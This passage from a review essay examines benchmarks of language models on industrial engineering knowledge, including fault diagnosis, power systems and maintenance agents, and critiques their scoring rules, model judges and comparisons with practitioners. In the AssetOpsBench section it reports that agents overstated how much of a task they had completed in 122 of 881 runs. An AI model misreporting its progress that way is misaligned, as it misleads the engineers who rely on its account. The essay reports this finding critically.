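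The sources are all public, so the models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues found almost no shared phrasing between the models' written answers and the source passages, so the models weren't reproducing the text from memory. They may still have learned the facts from those sources, but that matters little in a test of knowledge.

### Scores by model and sector

OpenAI's GPT-6-sol had the highest overall score, 0.829. GPT-5 scored 0.769, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.749, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.395. The overall scores combine results on right-or-wrong questions with marks for written answers, so 0.829 doesn't mean that GPT-6-sol was right 83% of the time.

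It also can't be compared with an engineer's score, because no engineers sat the test. (The next section covers tests that practitioners took as well.)

The researchers ran GPT-6-sol with extended reasoning switched off and GPT-5 with reasoning at the lowest setting, so both might do better in normal use. In a separate run, eleven models, including GPT-5 but not GPT-6-sol, worked through a sample of questions step by step. The average gain was only 0.028 on reasoning questions and 0.006 on engineering applications, while GPT-5 gained 0.016 and 0.012. These small gains suggest that the models mostly lacked facts, which more thinking can't supply.

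All 18 models did best on power and worst on metallurgy, with average scores of 0.759 and 0.595. Even GPT-6-sol fell from 0.876 to 0.783. Part of the gap comes from the mix of questions. Questions that ask for a specific number make up 43% of the memory questions in metallurgy and 8% of those in power. When Wang and colleagues gave every sector the same mix, metallurgy's shortfall against the other sectors' average on the option questions shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 5.4. The remaining shortfall is mainly in questions about processes and the factors that influence them.

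Questions about numbers were the hardest type of memory question for every model. GPT-6-sol got 26% of them wrong, compared with 4–7% for the other types, and GPT-5 got 43% wrong. In one question, models had to choose a suitable pH for treating acidic, manganese-bearing wastewater with a coagulant made from red mud, a waste product of alumina refining. The reference answer is 8, but GPT-5 chose 4, a natural guess for acidic wastewater.

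Some of these errors may again come from questions about a single paper's results. But the pattern should worry anyone who asks a chatbot for an oil pressure limit or a clearance, since real questions don't come with four options that include the right answer. Engineers should look up any number that a model gives from memory.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

The reasoning questions have the lowest average, 0.507, and that figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose options A, B and C are right and a model picks A and B. Under exact match it scores zero. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of chosen options that are right, here 1) with recall (the share of right options that the model chose, here 2/3):

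F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.8.

When Wang and colleagues rescored the same answers with F1, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.853. Reasoning had been the weakest level, but with F1 it scored higher than comprehension for 17 of the 18 models.

F1 is very generous here, though neither it nor exact match is the correct measure. In a sample of 100 reasoning questions, 45 had two correct options, 54 had three and one had four. A program that ticked every box without reading the questions would get an F1 of about 0.77, not far below the models' 0.853, but would score 0.01 under exact match.

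Exact-match scoring counts adding a wrong option and leaving out a right one as equally wrong, but the difference matters to an engineer. If the options are possible causes of a fault, an extra one leads to an unnecessary inspection, while a missing one might be the cause of the next breakdown. On reasoning questions, about 70% of the errors by OpenAI's models consisted only of adding wrong options, while about half of the errors by DeepSeek's models consisted only of leaving out right ones.

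The format of the question can matter even more. Wang and colleagues turned 350 engineering application questions into multiple choice, with three wrong answers written by Claude, and Qwen-Plus got 97% of them right. They also marked Qwen-Plus's written answers to a different sample of 350 questions, passing only those that covered every key point of the reference answer and contradicted none. Under this rule, 18% passed. Of the 195 answers that had scored at least eight out of ten under the usual marking scheme, 132 failed. A written diagnosis can therefore get a high mark despite a missing or wrong step.

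### How far model judges can be trusted

The 18 models wrote nearly 189,000 answers to the engineering application questions, too many for people to mark. Qwen-Plus scored each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference answer, and Wang and colleagues divided the scores by ten. Qwen-Plus had also written the questions and was one of the models tested.

To check the marking, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol and Qwen3.7-Plus mark all the answers again. Qwen-Plus was more lenient than both, with scores averaging 0.140 higher than GPT-6-sol's and 0.138 higher than Qwen3.7-Plus's. This had little effect on the ranking of the models, and Qwen-Plus didn't favour models from its own family.

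GPT-6-sol may have favoured its own answers when judging. It scored them 0.199 further ahead of those from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 than Qwen-Plus did. That could be bias, or GPT-6-sol may recognise good answers that a weaker judge marks down. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to use GPT-6-sol as the main judge.

Three experts then marked 50 of the answers independently, without knowing which model had written them or what scores the judges had given. The experts agreed well with one another, and their average score fell between the judges' scores.

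| Judge | Average difference from the experts | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (main judge) | 0.088 higher | 0.756 |
| GPT-6-sol | 0.058 lower | 0.907 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.020 lower | 0.759 |

If these differences hold for all the answers, correcting each judge's average lowers the score for the written questions from 0.686 in the main results to between 0.57 and 0.60. I would prefer the corrected score if the check were larger.

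The 50 answers average fewer than three per model, and for 12 of them an expert was unfamiliar with the topic or relied on machine translation. A sample like this can show that a judge is lenient overall, but not whether it grades answers on metallurgy as well as answers on power.

All three judges are also instructed to treat the reference answer as the truth, so their marks depend on it. One metallurgy question was about a stronger infrared signal from carbonyl, a chemical group written C=O, but apparently it was printed as "c=0", with a zero. GPT-5 took this to mean a signal near zero frequency, blamed the instrument and got 2 marks out of 10. A chemist would have recognized the misprint, so the low mark is fair in a way, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is ignorant of carbonyl groups.

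Experience with model judges in other fields is mixed. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had three attorneys and three candidate model judges mark the same 341 items, each a specific requirement that an answer either met or missed. Individual attorneys agreed with the majority of the three on 83.4% of items, and all the model judges did at least as well. The team then chose GPT-5.4, partly because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were fairly balanced (5.6% wrongly passed, 7.0% wrongly failed). Checking candidates before choosing one is better than checking a judge afterwards, and narrow yes-or-no items are probably easier to mark than an overall grade out of ten.

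*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of the petroleum industry with 1,200 questions from university exams, textbooks and professional qualification tests. Two models acting as judges marked the answers of eight models and the human-written reference answers. On short-answer questions, the references scored 6.47 out of 10, and all eight models scored higher, from 7.10 to 8.18. The researchers explain that the judges also gave credit for the models' written reasoning, while the references contained only conclusions. If so, the marks partly reward explanation, and an answer can outscore the reference without being more correct.

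The models scored much lower on questions that could be graded without a judge. The best scores were 65.3% on multiple choice (Kimi K2.5) and 74.3% on true/false (Gemini 3 Pro), and guessing on true/false gets 50%. Grok 4.2 tied for first on short answers but got only 28% on multiple choice. The results also contain an error, as GPT-5.4's multiple-choice scores in the three disciplines add up to 141 out of 300, but the ranking uses 125.

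### Why asking again is a weak check

An engineer who doubts an answer can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Some systems, including Wu's fault-diagnosis design, do this automatically.

To test how much can be learned from repetition, Wang and colleagues asked four models each reasoning question five times, with the usual random token sampling. GPT-5 got either all five answers right or all five wrong on 88.6% of the questions.

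On the Chinese questions, which make up most of the test, a single answer from GPT-5 was right 57.7% of the time, and at least one answer in five was right on 63.4% of questions. All five answers were wrong on the other 36.6%. An engineer who gets a wrong answer to one of these questions and asks four more times would therefore get only wrong answers in about 86.5% of cases (36.6% divided by the 42.3% of single answers that are wrong).

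Those wrong answers may differ from one another, so repeating the question would expose some of them. But consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. The small Qwen3-8B was the most consistent of the four models, with all five answers right or all five wrong on 95.0% of questions, yet it answered only about half of the Chinese questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was just 43.6%, so repeating a question would often reveal its uncertainty.

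Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the worst case, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They asked models general science and trivia questions and drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

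One test used a detector that flags an answer when repeated answers disagree. Its score is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. The low scores are expected because the detector relies on disagreement between answers.

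A different model is a better check than asking the same model again. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6% of the time. The two models tested are old, though, and the questions weren't industrial. In IndustrialKnowEval, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong answer on 6.8% of the questions with options. Some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. To catch such mistakes, PetroBench used human reviewers to check questions that several models got wrong. Where the answer key is right, a second model would probably confirm the first one's error on these questions.

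### Power and nuclear engineering

Specialists rather than AI models wrote the questions in two tests for the power sector. The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body, had 94 experts prepare more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics. EPRI (2025) reports that leading models scored 83–86% on multiple-choice questions. When the same questions required written answers, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points, and the top models scored 46–71% on expert-level questions.

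Scores fell more for some models than for others. Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) show that, with scores weighted towards the harder questions, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 67% and Grok 4 from 88% to 52%. The models could search the web in both rounds, so these aren't strictly closed-book results, but search had added at most four points on multiple choice and probably made little difference here.

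The other power test, *PS-HalluBench*, is smaller and harder. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote its 200 questions by hand and marked all the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Their two sets of marks agreed on 97.85% of answers before discussion. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, got 73.5% right. Its weakest scores were 60% on numerical questions and 62.5% on questions that require finding which voltages, lines or generators in a network exceed their limits. Power was the easiest sector in IndustrialKnowEval, but many questions there ask for a concept or a method, while these need a calculation for one particular network.

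Unlike IndustrialKnowEval, PS-HalluBench also tests whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer. Across the ten models, several of them small, 78% of answers were right when the question contained enough information and 41% when it didn't. GPT-5.4 did much better, scoring 87.5% on the two kinds combined, though on only 40 questions.

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of nuclear engineering with 1,239 questions based on a standard textbook. The best overall score was 79%, from gpt-oss-120B, a model that a company can run on its own computers. The best score on the 750 true/false questions was 80%. On numerical questions, the best score was 79%, even though answers within 15% of the reference counted as correct. That tolerance is reasonable for checking whether a model knows the method, but it is too loose for many design limits. A model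 graded the short written answers, and the researchers haven't yet compared its grades with those of experts.

These scores don't measure how well a model would do with access to the plant's own documents. In PS-HalluBench, GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the questions about how a network is connected when working from memory or the question itself, and 97.5% once the researchers supplied verified connection data.

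## Models and practitioners answering the same questions

A model's score on a knowledge test is hard to interpret without knowing how engineers would do on the same questions. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at IBM, tested 29 language models and gave a small sample of the same questions to nine practitioners. The task is close to the one facing the operator of Chiller 6, who has to decide what probably caused an alert.

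### How an alert rule becomes a test question

The questions come from 118 rules that a real monitoring system uses. Ten specialists developed the rules over seven years, starting with 18 rules for three types of equipment and expanding to 16 types. The specialists had 10 to 15 years of experience and held professional certificates in fields such as energy management and reliability. Each rule includes conditions on sensor readings, how long those conditions must last, and a list of possible causes or repairs for a technician to check.

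One chiller rule fires when the machine is off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The question based on it has four options: excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters, and excess equipment left on. The answer is the oil heater, which keeps the oil at the right thickness while the machine is stopped.

Many rules contain an "or", so more than one situation can set them off. Take a rule of the form (c1 or c2) and c3, where c1 is "the heating valve is more than 10% open", c2 is "the preheat valve is more than 10% open" and c3 is "the air handling unit is running". Software rewrites it as

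(c1 and c3) or (c2 and c3).

Each bracket contains a complete set of conditions that would trigger the alert, so the rule gives two scenarios, one with the heating valve open and one with the preheat valve open. The real rule these conditions come from also has an either-or condition on air temperature, so it gives four scenarios.

The software combines each scenario with the causes on the rule's list and with wrong options from other rules. This turned 118 rules into 6,690 questions. In 5,180 of them, which the researchers call selection questions, the task is to pick the likely cause. In the other 1,510, the task is to pick the option that doesn't belong.

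An answer counts as correct if the people who wrote the rule listed it. The wrong options come from rules with very different conditions so that they are unlikely to be right too, but this doesn't always work. A specialist who reviewed the oil heater question remarked that "excess equipment is on" could also be right, since the heater is a piece of equipment that is on. Another printed example has both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" among its options.

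In a third example, a pump's speed isn't changing although the pressure is well off its target. The listed answer is that the pressure sensors need calibration or repair. The reviewing specialist thought that the speed controller might be in manual mode, or that the control system had failed, but neither was among the options. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a good engineer wouldn't score 100%.

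Air handling units account for 55 of the rules and 58% of the questions, and chillers for 11 rules and 7% of the questions. De Silva and colleagues therefore report a macro average, the average of a model's scores on the 16 equipment types. However, four of the types have only one rule each, so a quarter of the macro average depends on four rules.

Research in this field has a similar slant. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews nine papers on fault diagnosis, most of them about air handling units and chillers. None covers heat pumps, whose faults show up in different sensor readings.

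### Nine practitioners and 29 models

For the human comparison, De Silva and colleagues drew 40 selection questions covering ten types of equipment and recruited nine engineering practitioners from their research network. Each practitioner answered all 40 questions in one session, without looking anything up.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine practitioners | 45.0% | 25.0% | 67.5% |
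| 29 language models | 56.0% | 25.0% | 80.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on average, so neither the weakest practitioner nor the weakest model did better than chance. Seven models scored higher than the best practitioner, but none by a statistically significant margin. The best model got 32 of the 40 questions right (80%) and the best practitioner got 27 (67.5%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 65% to 90%, which includes the practitioner's score.

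Six models scored significantly above the practitioners' average, but the significance test treats that average as exactly 45.0%. With nine people whose scores varied this much, the average for similar practitioners could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. Allowing for that uncertainty, the best models would probably still score higher than practitioners, but a typical model might not.

The people who wrote the rules were certified specialists in fault detection, but none of the nine practitioners was. Six reported some experience with reliability and engineering, and three, including the top scorer, reported basic familiarity. Half of the questions were about air handling units, but only one person listed such units as equipment they had worked with, and one other listed heating and ventilation equipment in general.

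De Silva and colleagues conclude that working with the equipment isn't enough to answer the questions, because the four people with experience of air handling units or chillers averaged 41.9%, slightly below the whole panel's average. But two of the four listed experience only with chillers and refrigeration equipment, and the test had just three chiller questions. Four people are also too few to show that experience makes no difference.

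The most puzzling result is that all nine practitioners got the same 12 questions wrong. If they had all been guessing, the chance of all nine missing a given question would be 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, so this would happen on about three questions out of 40. Twelve is far too many to be chance, so something must have drawn the practitioners to particular wrong options or away from the right one.

One explanation is that the practitioners lacked specialist knowledge. The rule writers had labelled all 12 questions "Entry-Level", and the top model got ten of them right. The other explanation is that some of the listed answers are odd. Most models also missed answers like "Larger AHU problem" and "Heating issues with the AHU" (air handling unit). An engineer might well skip these because they are too vague to act on.

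Five of the 12 questions were easy for the models, and at least 21 of the 29 models answered each correctly. In these questions, the wording of the correct answer tended to overlap with that of the conditions. For example, the answer "Pump problems (VFD problems)" was correct for conditions about coolant pressure. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from spotting related words, which practitioners would be less inclined to do.

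Testing a group of certified specialists on the same questions could settle much of this. If they scored 90%, the answer key would be sound and the practitioners would have known too little, whereas a score of 60% would put the key in doubt. One way to find such specialists is through a professional qualification like the ASHRAE Certified HVAC Designer examination. Researchers have already tested GPT-4 and LLaMA models on that exam, according to *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025). De Silva and colleagues write that the leading models exceed the level of the practitioners on their panel, but they don't claim that the models match certified specialists.

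A comparison in which nobody can look anything up favours the side that has memorised more, usually the language model. But at work, an engineer can open the manual, check the maintenance history or go and look at the machine.

### How scores change when the questions change

The researchers altered the questions in several ways to test whether the models understood them. The simplest change was to offer ten options instead of four. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, fell from 73.6% to 59.8%. Only five of the 29 models stayed above 50%.

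Part of this drop occurs because guesses are less likely to be right with ten options than with four. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score with four options is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 73.6% implies that k is about 65%. With ten options the same model would score 65% + 35%/10, or about 68%. It would therefore lose about five of the nearly 14 points even if the new options never misled it.

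The remaining nine points or so reflect the difficulty of telling similar causes apart. The additional wrong options for selection questions come from rules with similar conditions, which makes them more tempting but also more likely to be defensible. Either way, ten options are closer to the real problem, because an alert doesn't arrive with three obviously wrong causes and one right one. A program that used no language model and picked the option whose text was most similar to the question beat about half of the models on this version.

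The researchers also changed the questions without changing their meaning. They shuffled the options and conditions, relabelled the options (for instance, P, Q and R instead of A, B and C) and reworded the question. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score stayed about the same, so an engineer who saw only that score would think the model was stable. But it answered 58.7% of the original questions correctly and only 48% correctly in both versions, so nearly one in five of its originally correct answers became wrong.

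Some of the figures in this experiment can't be right, however. Mistral Medium is listed as correct on 21% of the altered questions but on 34% when it has to be correct on both versions, and the second figure can't be higher than the first. Mistral Small's results have the same problem, but the leading models' results don't.

In DiagnosticIQ, rewriting the conditions as ordinary prose lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models, and by 2.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral Large wrote most of the new wording, which may have introduced errors, because a paraphrase can easily change the problem. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering calculations, experts rejected 39 paraphrases that had passed every automatic check, mostly because a qualifier was missing or had changed. On the paraphrases the experts kept, the models' scores for their derivations changed by at most 0.023.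 So models may cope better with rewording than DiagnosticIQ suggests, at least when the rewording is accurate and the problem is a calculation.

The most worrying result comes from a test in which the researchers changed every "greater than" in a rule to "less than" and vice versa, and added the option "None of the above". The reversed oil heater rule describes a chiller that is off and drawing less than 5 kilowatts, which is normal. The original answer no longer fits, so the model should choose "None of the above".

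| Model | Chose the listed answer, original conditions | Chose the same answer, reversed conditions | Chose "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% |

(The first column gives accuracy over all questions, not the macro average.)

De Silva and colleagues later extended this experiment to eight models, none of which chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time. They conclude that models recognise the general shape of a rule instead of checking its conditions. They also suggest that more capable models are more confidently wrong, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer most often. The table doesn't support this second claim, because each of the three models chose the old answer about 81% or 82% as often as it had before the reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 kept more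 old answers mainly because it had answered more questions correctly at first.

The result is somewhat less alarming for two reasons. First, the reversed questions are still about the most likely cause, which implies that something is wrong, so a few of the old answers may still be reasonable. A badly calibrated sensor, for example, can read too low as well as too high. The researchers checked the reversed questions by hand, though, so such cases are probably few. Second, in the monitoring system itself, ordinary software checks the conditions and shows the alert only when they are true, so a model there would never be given a reversed rule.

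The weakness matters more when an engineer describes the situation in a chat window. If the engineer types that the oil pressure is above the limit, but low pressure is the more common fault, the model may give the usual explanation for low pressure. The obvious safeguard is to have ordinary software compare the readings with the limits and use the model only to suggest causes.

*FailureSensorIQ*, an earlier IBM test on which sensors reveal which failures, showed a similar pattern. Some models with strong reasoning came close to expert level, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers altered the questions or added distractions.

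The leading models also seem to do more than match words. In 60% of the selection questions, at least one word in the conditions also appears in exactly one option. When De Silva and colleagues replaced all such words with a placeholder, the scores of the four leading models fell by only 2.1 points on average. The models seem to have learned a good deal about which faults go with which equipment, even if they make mistakes about the direction of a comparison.

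Five specialists also rated Mistral Large's explanations for 27 questions and mostly approved of them. The specialists agreed only weakly with each other, and because the questions were unaltered, the ratings don't show how good the explanations are when a rule is unusual.

### Why 5,180 questions count as far fewer

The 5,180 selection questions come from 118 rules, or about 44 per rule. Many are near copies, with the same conditions and different wrong options. A model will get most of the questions on a rule right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned the relevant fact, such as why a stopped chiller draws power. Answers after the first few on each rule therefore provide little new information.

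Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if questions on the same rule are no more alike than questions on different rules, and 1 if a model always gets all or none of a rule's questions right. With N questions in groups of average size m, the effective number of independent questions is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

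De Silva and colleagues calculate an average ρ of 0.896. Dividing the 5,180 questions by about 1 + 44 × 0.896, or roughly 40, gives the equivalent of about 130 independent questions. For a score of 75%, this increases the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

The figure of 130 is probably too low. If ρ were really 0.9, a model would get all or none of the questions right on nearly every rule, but only 7.3% of model-rule pairs have scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Scores on individual rules have a standard deviation of 0.22, whereas a ρ of 0.9 would require about 0.4. The researchers also calculated the margins more directly, treating a model's score on each rule as one observation. These margins are about 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, as they would be with about 500 independent questions.

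Under either correction, the leading models are too close to rank. Averaged over rules, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.9% (95% interval 72.0% to 79.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.0% (70.9% to 79.1%). A rule-by-rule test of these top two models gives a p-value of 0.51, so a gap this large would often appear by chance between two equally good models. None of the differences among the four closest leading models is statistically significant on this kind of test. Cost, security and performance on the company's own equipment are better grounds for choosing between them.

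The repetition also affects the estimate of how much money the models could save. The people who wrote the rules attached a range of savings to each one, and the researchers added up these ranges for every question a model answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total, at $3.1 million to $4.8 million. If the researchers added the savings question by question, as they describe, a rule with dozens of questions counts dozens of times. The totals may be useful for comparing models but not for predicting what a company would save.

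Answers also recur across equipment. The test has 193 distinct causes and repairs, and the rules for air handling units use 172 of them. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions about air handling units, its score on all the other equipment rose from 66.9% to 80.3%. They take this as evidence that the training carries over from one type of machine to another. Some of the training may well carry over, but the model had also seen most of the possible answers.

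The newest models in the results are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The table doesn't include GPT-6-sol, which had the top score on IndustrialKnowEval. Models of that generation may well do better, since OpenAI's scores had already risen from 65.9% with GPT-5 to 73.3% with GPT-5.4. But newer models don't always do better at this task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8%, nearly six points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only a new run of the test can show whether the newest models still overlook reversed conditions.

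### Other tests that people have taken

A robotics expert did far better than five models on the same 60 questions from *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can understand the sensor readings of a robot arm. The same program graded all the answers. Each question comes with a few seconds of data on up to 30 channels, such as joint position and torque. The researchers reduced the data from at least 83 readings a second to about ten.

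| Type of question | Number | Expert | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing | 13 | 0.962 | 0.712 | 0.635 |
| What follows from an event, such as a collision | 37 | 0.980 | 0.662 | 0.444 |
| What would have happened in other circumstances | 10 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The expert took two working days and wrote analysis software for the task, while the models received the numbers as text and had no tools. The comparison is unfair to the models in one sense, but it is close to how engineers work. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a calculator-like programming environment, a forecasting tool and access to manuals, its overall benchmark score hardly changed. The programming environment raised scores by about 20 points on some questions about the robot's state, but the forecasting tool worsened its answers to the "what would have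 happened" questions.

Only one expert took part, and the researchers lost that person's individual answers before they could release them. The gap on the first two types of question is so wide that a second expert would probably not reverse it. The result for the third type is based on only ten questions, so it shows very little.

FactoryBench has no human score for its task most like maintenance work, naming the fault and describing the repair. GPT-5.1 did best of the models, with 21.5% of the available marks. It also recognised only 14% of the healthy recordings as healthy. In a plant, a system like that would send technicians to inspect machines with nothing wrong.

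DiagnosticIQ gives the model a short list of conditions that someone has already drawn from the raw data, and the model has to recall what usually causes them. In FactoryBench, the model has to work out from the numbers what is happening. The models beat most of the practitioners on DiagnosticIQ but did much worse than the expert on FactoryBench. The practitioners worked from memory, while the expert was a specialist with time and software.

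A licensing exam avoids having to choose a panel, because the regulator has already decided how much a person needs to know. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used the fundamentals exam that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set for reactor operators until 2021. It had 50 multiple-choice questions, and candidates needed at least 80% to pass. The team tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a utility could run on a single workstation, on 14 past papers.

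Without extra training, the model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. After fine-tuning on explanations for 3,577 other questions from the Commission's question banks, and with retrieval from engineering handbooks, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight. Passing is a matter of luck this close to the 80% pass mark, since someone with a true ability of exactly 80% would pass a 50-question paper a little over half the time.

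The researchers removed training questions whose text matched an exam question. Some reworded versions remained, which probably raised the scores a little. But the Commission took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper from question banks that human candidates could also study, so the model didn't have an unfair advantage overall. The exam covers only general knowledge, such as reactor physics and pumps. Operators also had to pass a written exam on their own plant and a practical test, and Hwang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

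*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 79–80% on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. Without the candidates' results, readers can't tell whether that score is outstanding or ordinary, so using a human exam doesn't by itself show how models compare with people.

Human scores can also come from something other than people taking the test. *EngiBench* (2025) reports average scores of about 8.7 for human experts and about 7.1 for GPT-4.1 on its open-ended engineering tasks. The human scores are based on official solutions, which people usually prepare with more time and care than exam answers. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old.

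The best-known comparison of models and practitioners is from chemistry. In ChemBench, the best models scored higher on average than the best of the participating chemists. That result is now fairly old, and according to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), test-takers can often answer the multiple-choice questions by eliminating options instead of reasoning about the chemistry. GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 only 64%, so the test doesn't distinguish well between models that reason and models that don't.

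*ChemExplain* (2026) shows how much a human score depends on who takes the test. Eight chemists answered 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, with a best score of 80.0%. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly with the models' scores, which cover the full set of questions. One chemist correctly answered 94.1% of the questions in his own specialty. A similar test for DiagnosticIQ would have a chiller specialist answer the chiller questions.

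## Experiments that keep the model and change its data source

In most of the tests so far, a model answered from memory or from a short description in the question, but an industrial knowledge model can also use the plant's records. To measure what those records add, researchers can give one model the same questions twice, with a different data source each time, and mark both sets of answers the same way. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attempt something like this, and many of them build on AssetOpsBench.

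### AssetOpsBench and its current scores

Patel and colleagues spent 18 months writing the benchmark's 141 questions with reliability engineers. Four specialised agents help answer them. One fetches sensor readings, one links failures to sensors, one makes forecasts and one analyses work orders. Ninety-nine of the questions need a single agent, and the other 42 need several.

Each question comes with a written description of what a good answer contains. A model judge, Llama 4 Maverick, compares this with the full record of the agent's actions and scores whether the agent completed the task, fetched the right data and verified the result. The best early system used OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and scored 65% for completion and 77% for fetching the right data. In this system, a supervising agent called the specialists one at a time and read each result before choosing the next step. When gpt-4.1 had to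 plan all the steps in advance, completion fell to 38% with the same data.

Smaller models did well on some kinds of question and very badly on others. Granite 3.3, an IBM model with eight billion parameters, completed 18 of 22 tasks about failures and sensors but only 2 of 36 about work orders. The larger Llama 3 70B completed 7 of the 36. Work-order questions require the agent to write code to search maintenance records, so better-organised data might help most with these.

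In the records of 881 runs, Patel and colleagues counted 122 cases in which an agent overstated how much of the task it had completed. An engineer who read only the final answer would probably miss the overstatement.

Since then, the top completion score has hardly moved. Patel and colleagues let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent for clarification, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 59% to 66%. Scores on other equipment vary widely. Agents completed about 27% of 15 tasks on a metro train's compressor, but nearly all of 42 tasks from a live asset-health system.

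The best public planning score in the 2025 competition on the benchmark was higher, at 72.73% (8 of 11 questions). Every team had to use Llama 3 70B, so the competition tested prompts and program code more than models. In the other track, on carrying out plans, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* reports a correlation of −0.13 across 13 teams between public scores and scores on 11 hidden questions about new types of equipment. The public leader fell from 8 right to 5, while two teams rose from 5 to 7. The correlation is very uncertain with so few teams and questions, but a public score like this is a poor basis for a plant manager's choice of system.

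All these models are now old, and newer ones are considerably stronger at related work, such as building predictive models from sensor data on batteries, trucks and other equipment. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), agents running on four frontier models cut a baseline's error by 31% to 43%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's Astra, improved about as much on little-known datasets as on famous ones, so it probably wasn't just recalling published solutions. Nearly one in ten of its runs still produced a predictor worse than the baseline.

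### GPT-4 with documents and with a graph

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used 139 of the AssetOpsBench questions and changed the model's data source. In the original system, tools fetch documents and files, and the model does the counting and matching itself. In theirs, the model writes queries over a knowledge graph and gets one retry if a query fails. The graph includes 11 machines, 110 sensors, 12 failure modes and 6,256 dated events.

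Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's main result is that the same GPT-4 rises from 65% with documents to 82% with the graph, and that two later OpenAI models reach 83%. But the 65% is the model judge's completion score, while the 82% is a pass rate from the benchmark's test software. When they also marked their answers with the judge's instructions, most of the gain disappeared.

| System | Pass rate from the test software | Completion score from a model judge |
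|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 with documents (published result) | not given | 65% |
| GPT-4 with the graph | 82% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o with the graph | 83% | 69.3% |
| gpt-4.1 with the graph | 83% | 70.8% |

The baseline is also doubtful. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the published 65% to GPT-4, but Patel and colleagues report it for gpt-4.1, and GPT-4 isn't among the seven models they list. The fairest comparison is therefore between gpt-4.1 with documents and gpt-4.1 with the graph, where the gain is about 6 points rather than 17. With 139 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a gain this size could easily be due to chance.

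Even those two scores came from different judges. Patel and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with four human experts much better than gpt-4.1, which matched them only 69% of the time. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used GPT-4o and acknowledge that this weakens the comparison.

The graph system was worse at fetching the right data, scoring 0.51 against 0.77 for gpt-4.1 with documents. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this entirely to the questions that need a forecast, which no graph query can produce, but those questions can't explain the whole gap. By their count, about 35 of the 139 questions need forecasting tools. Even if all 35 scored zero, the other 104 would have averaged about 0.68, still below 0.77.

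The forecasting questions also show how easily the test software passes answers. It passed 21 of the 23 answers to questions meant for the forecasting agent alone, while the judge gave the same group a score of zero for fetching data.

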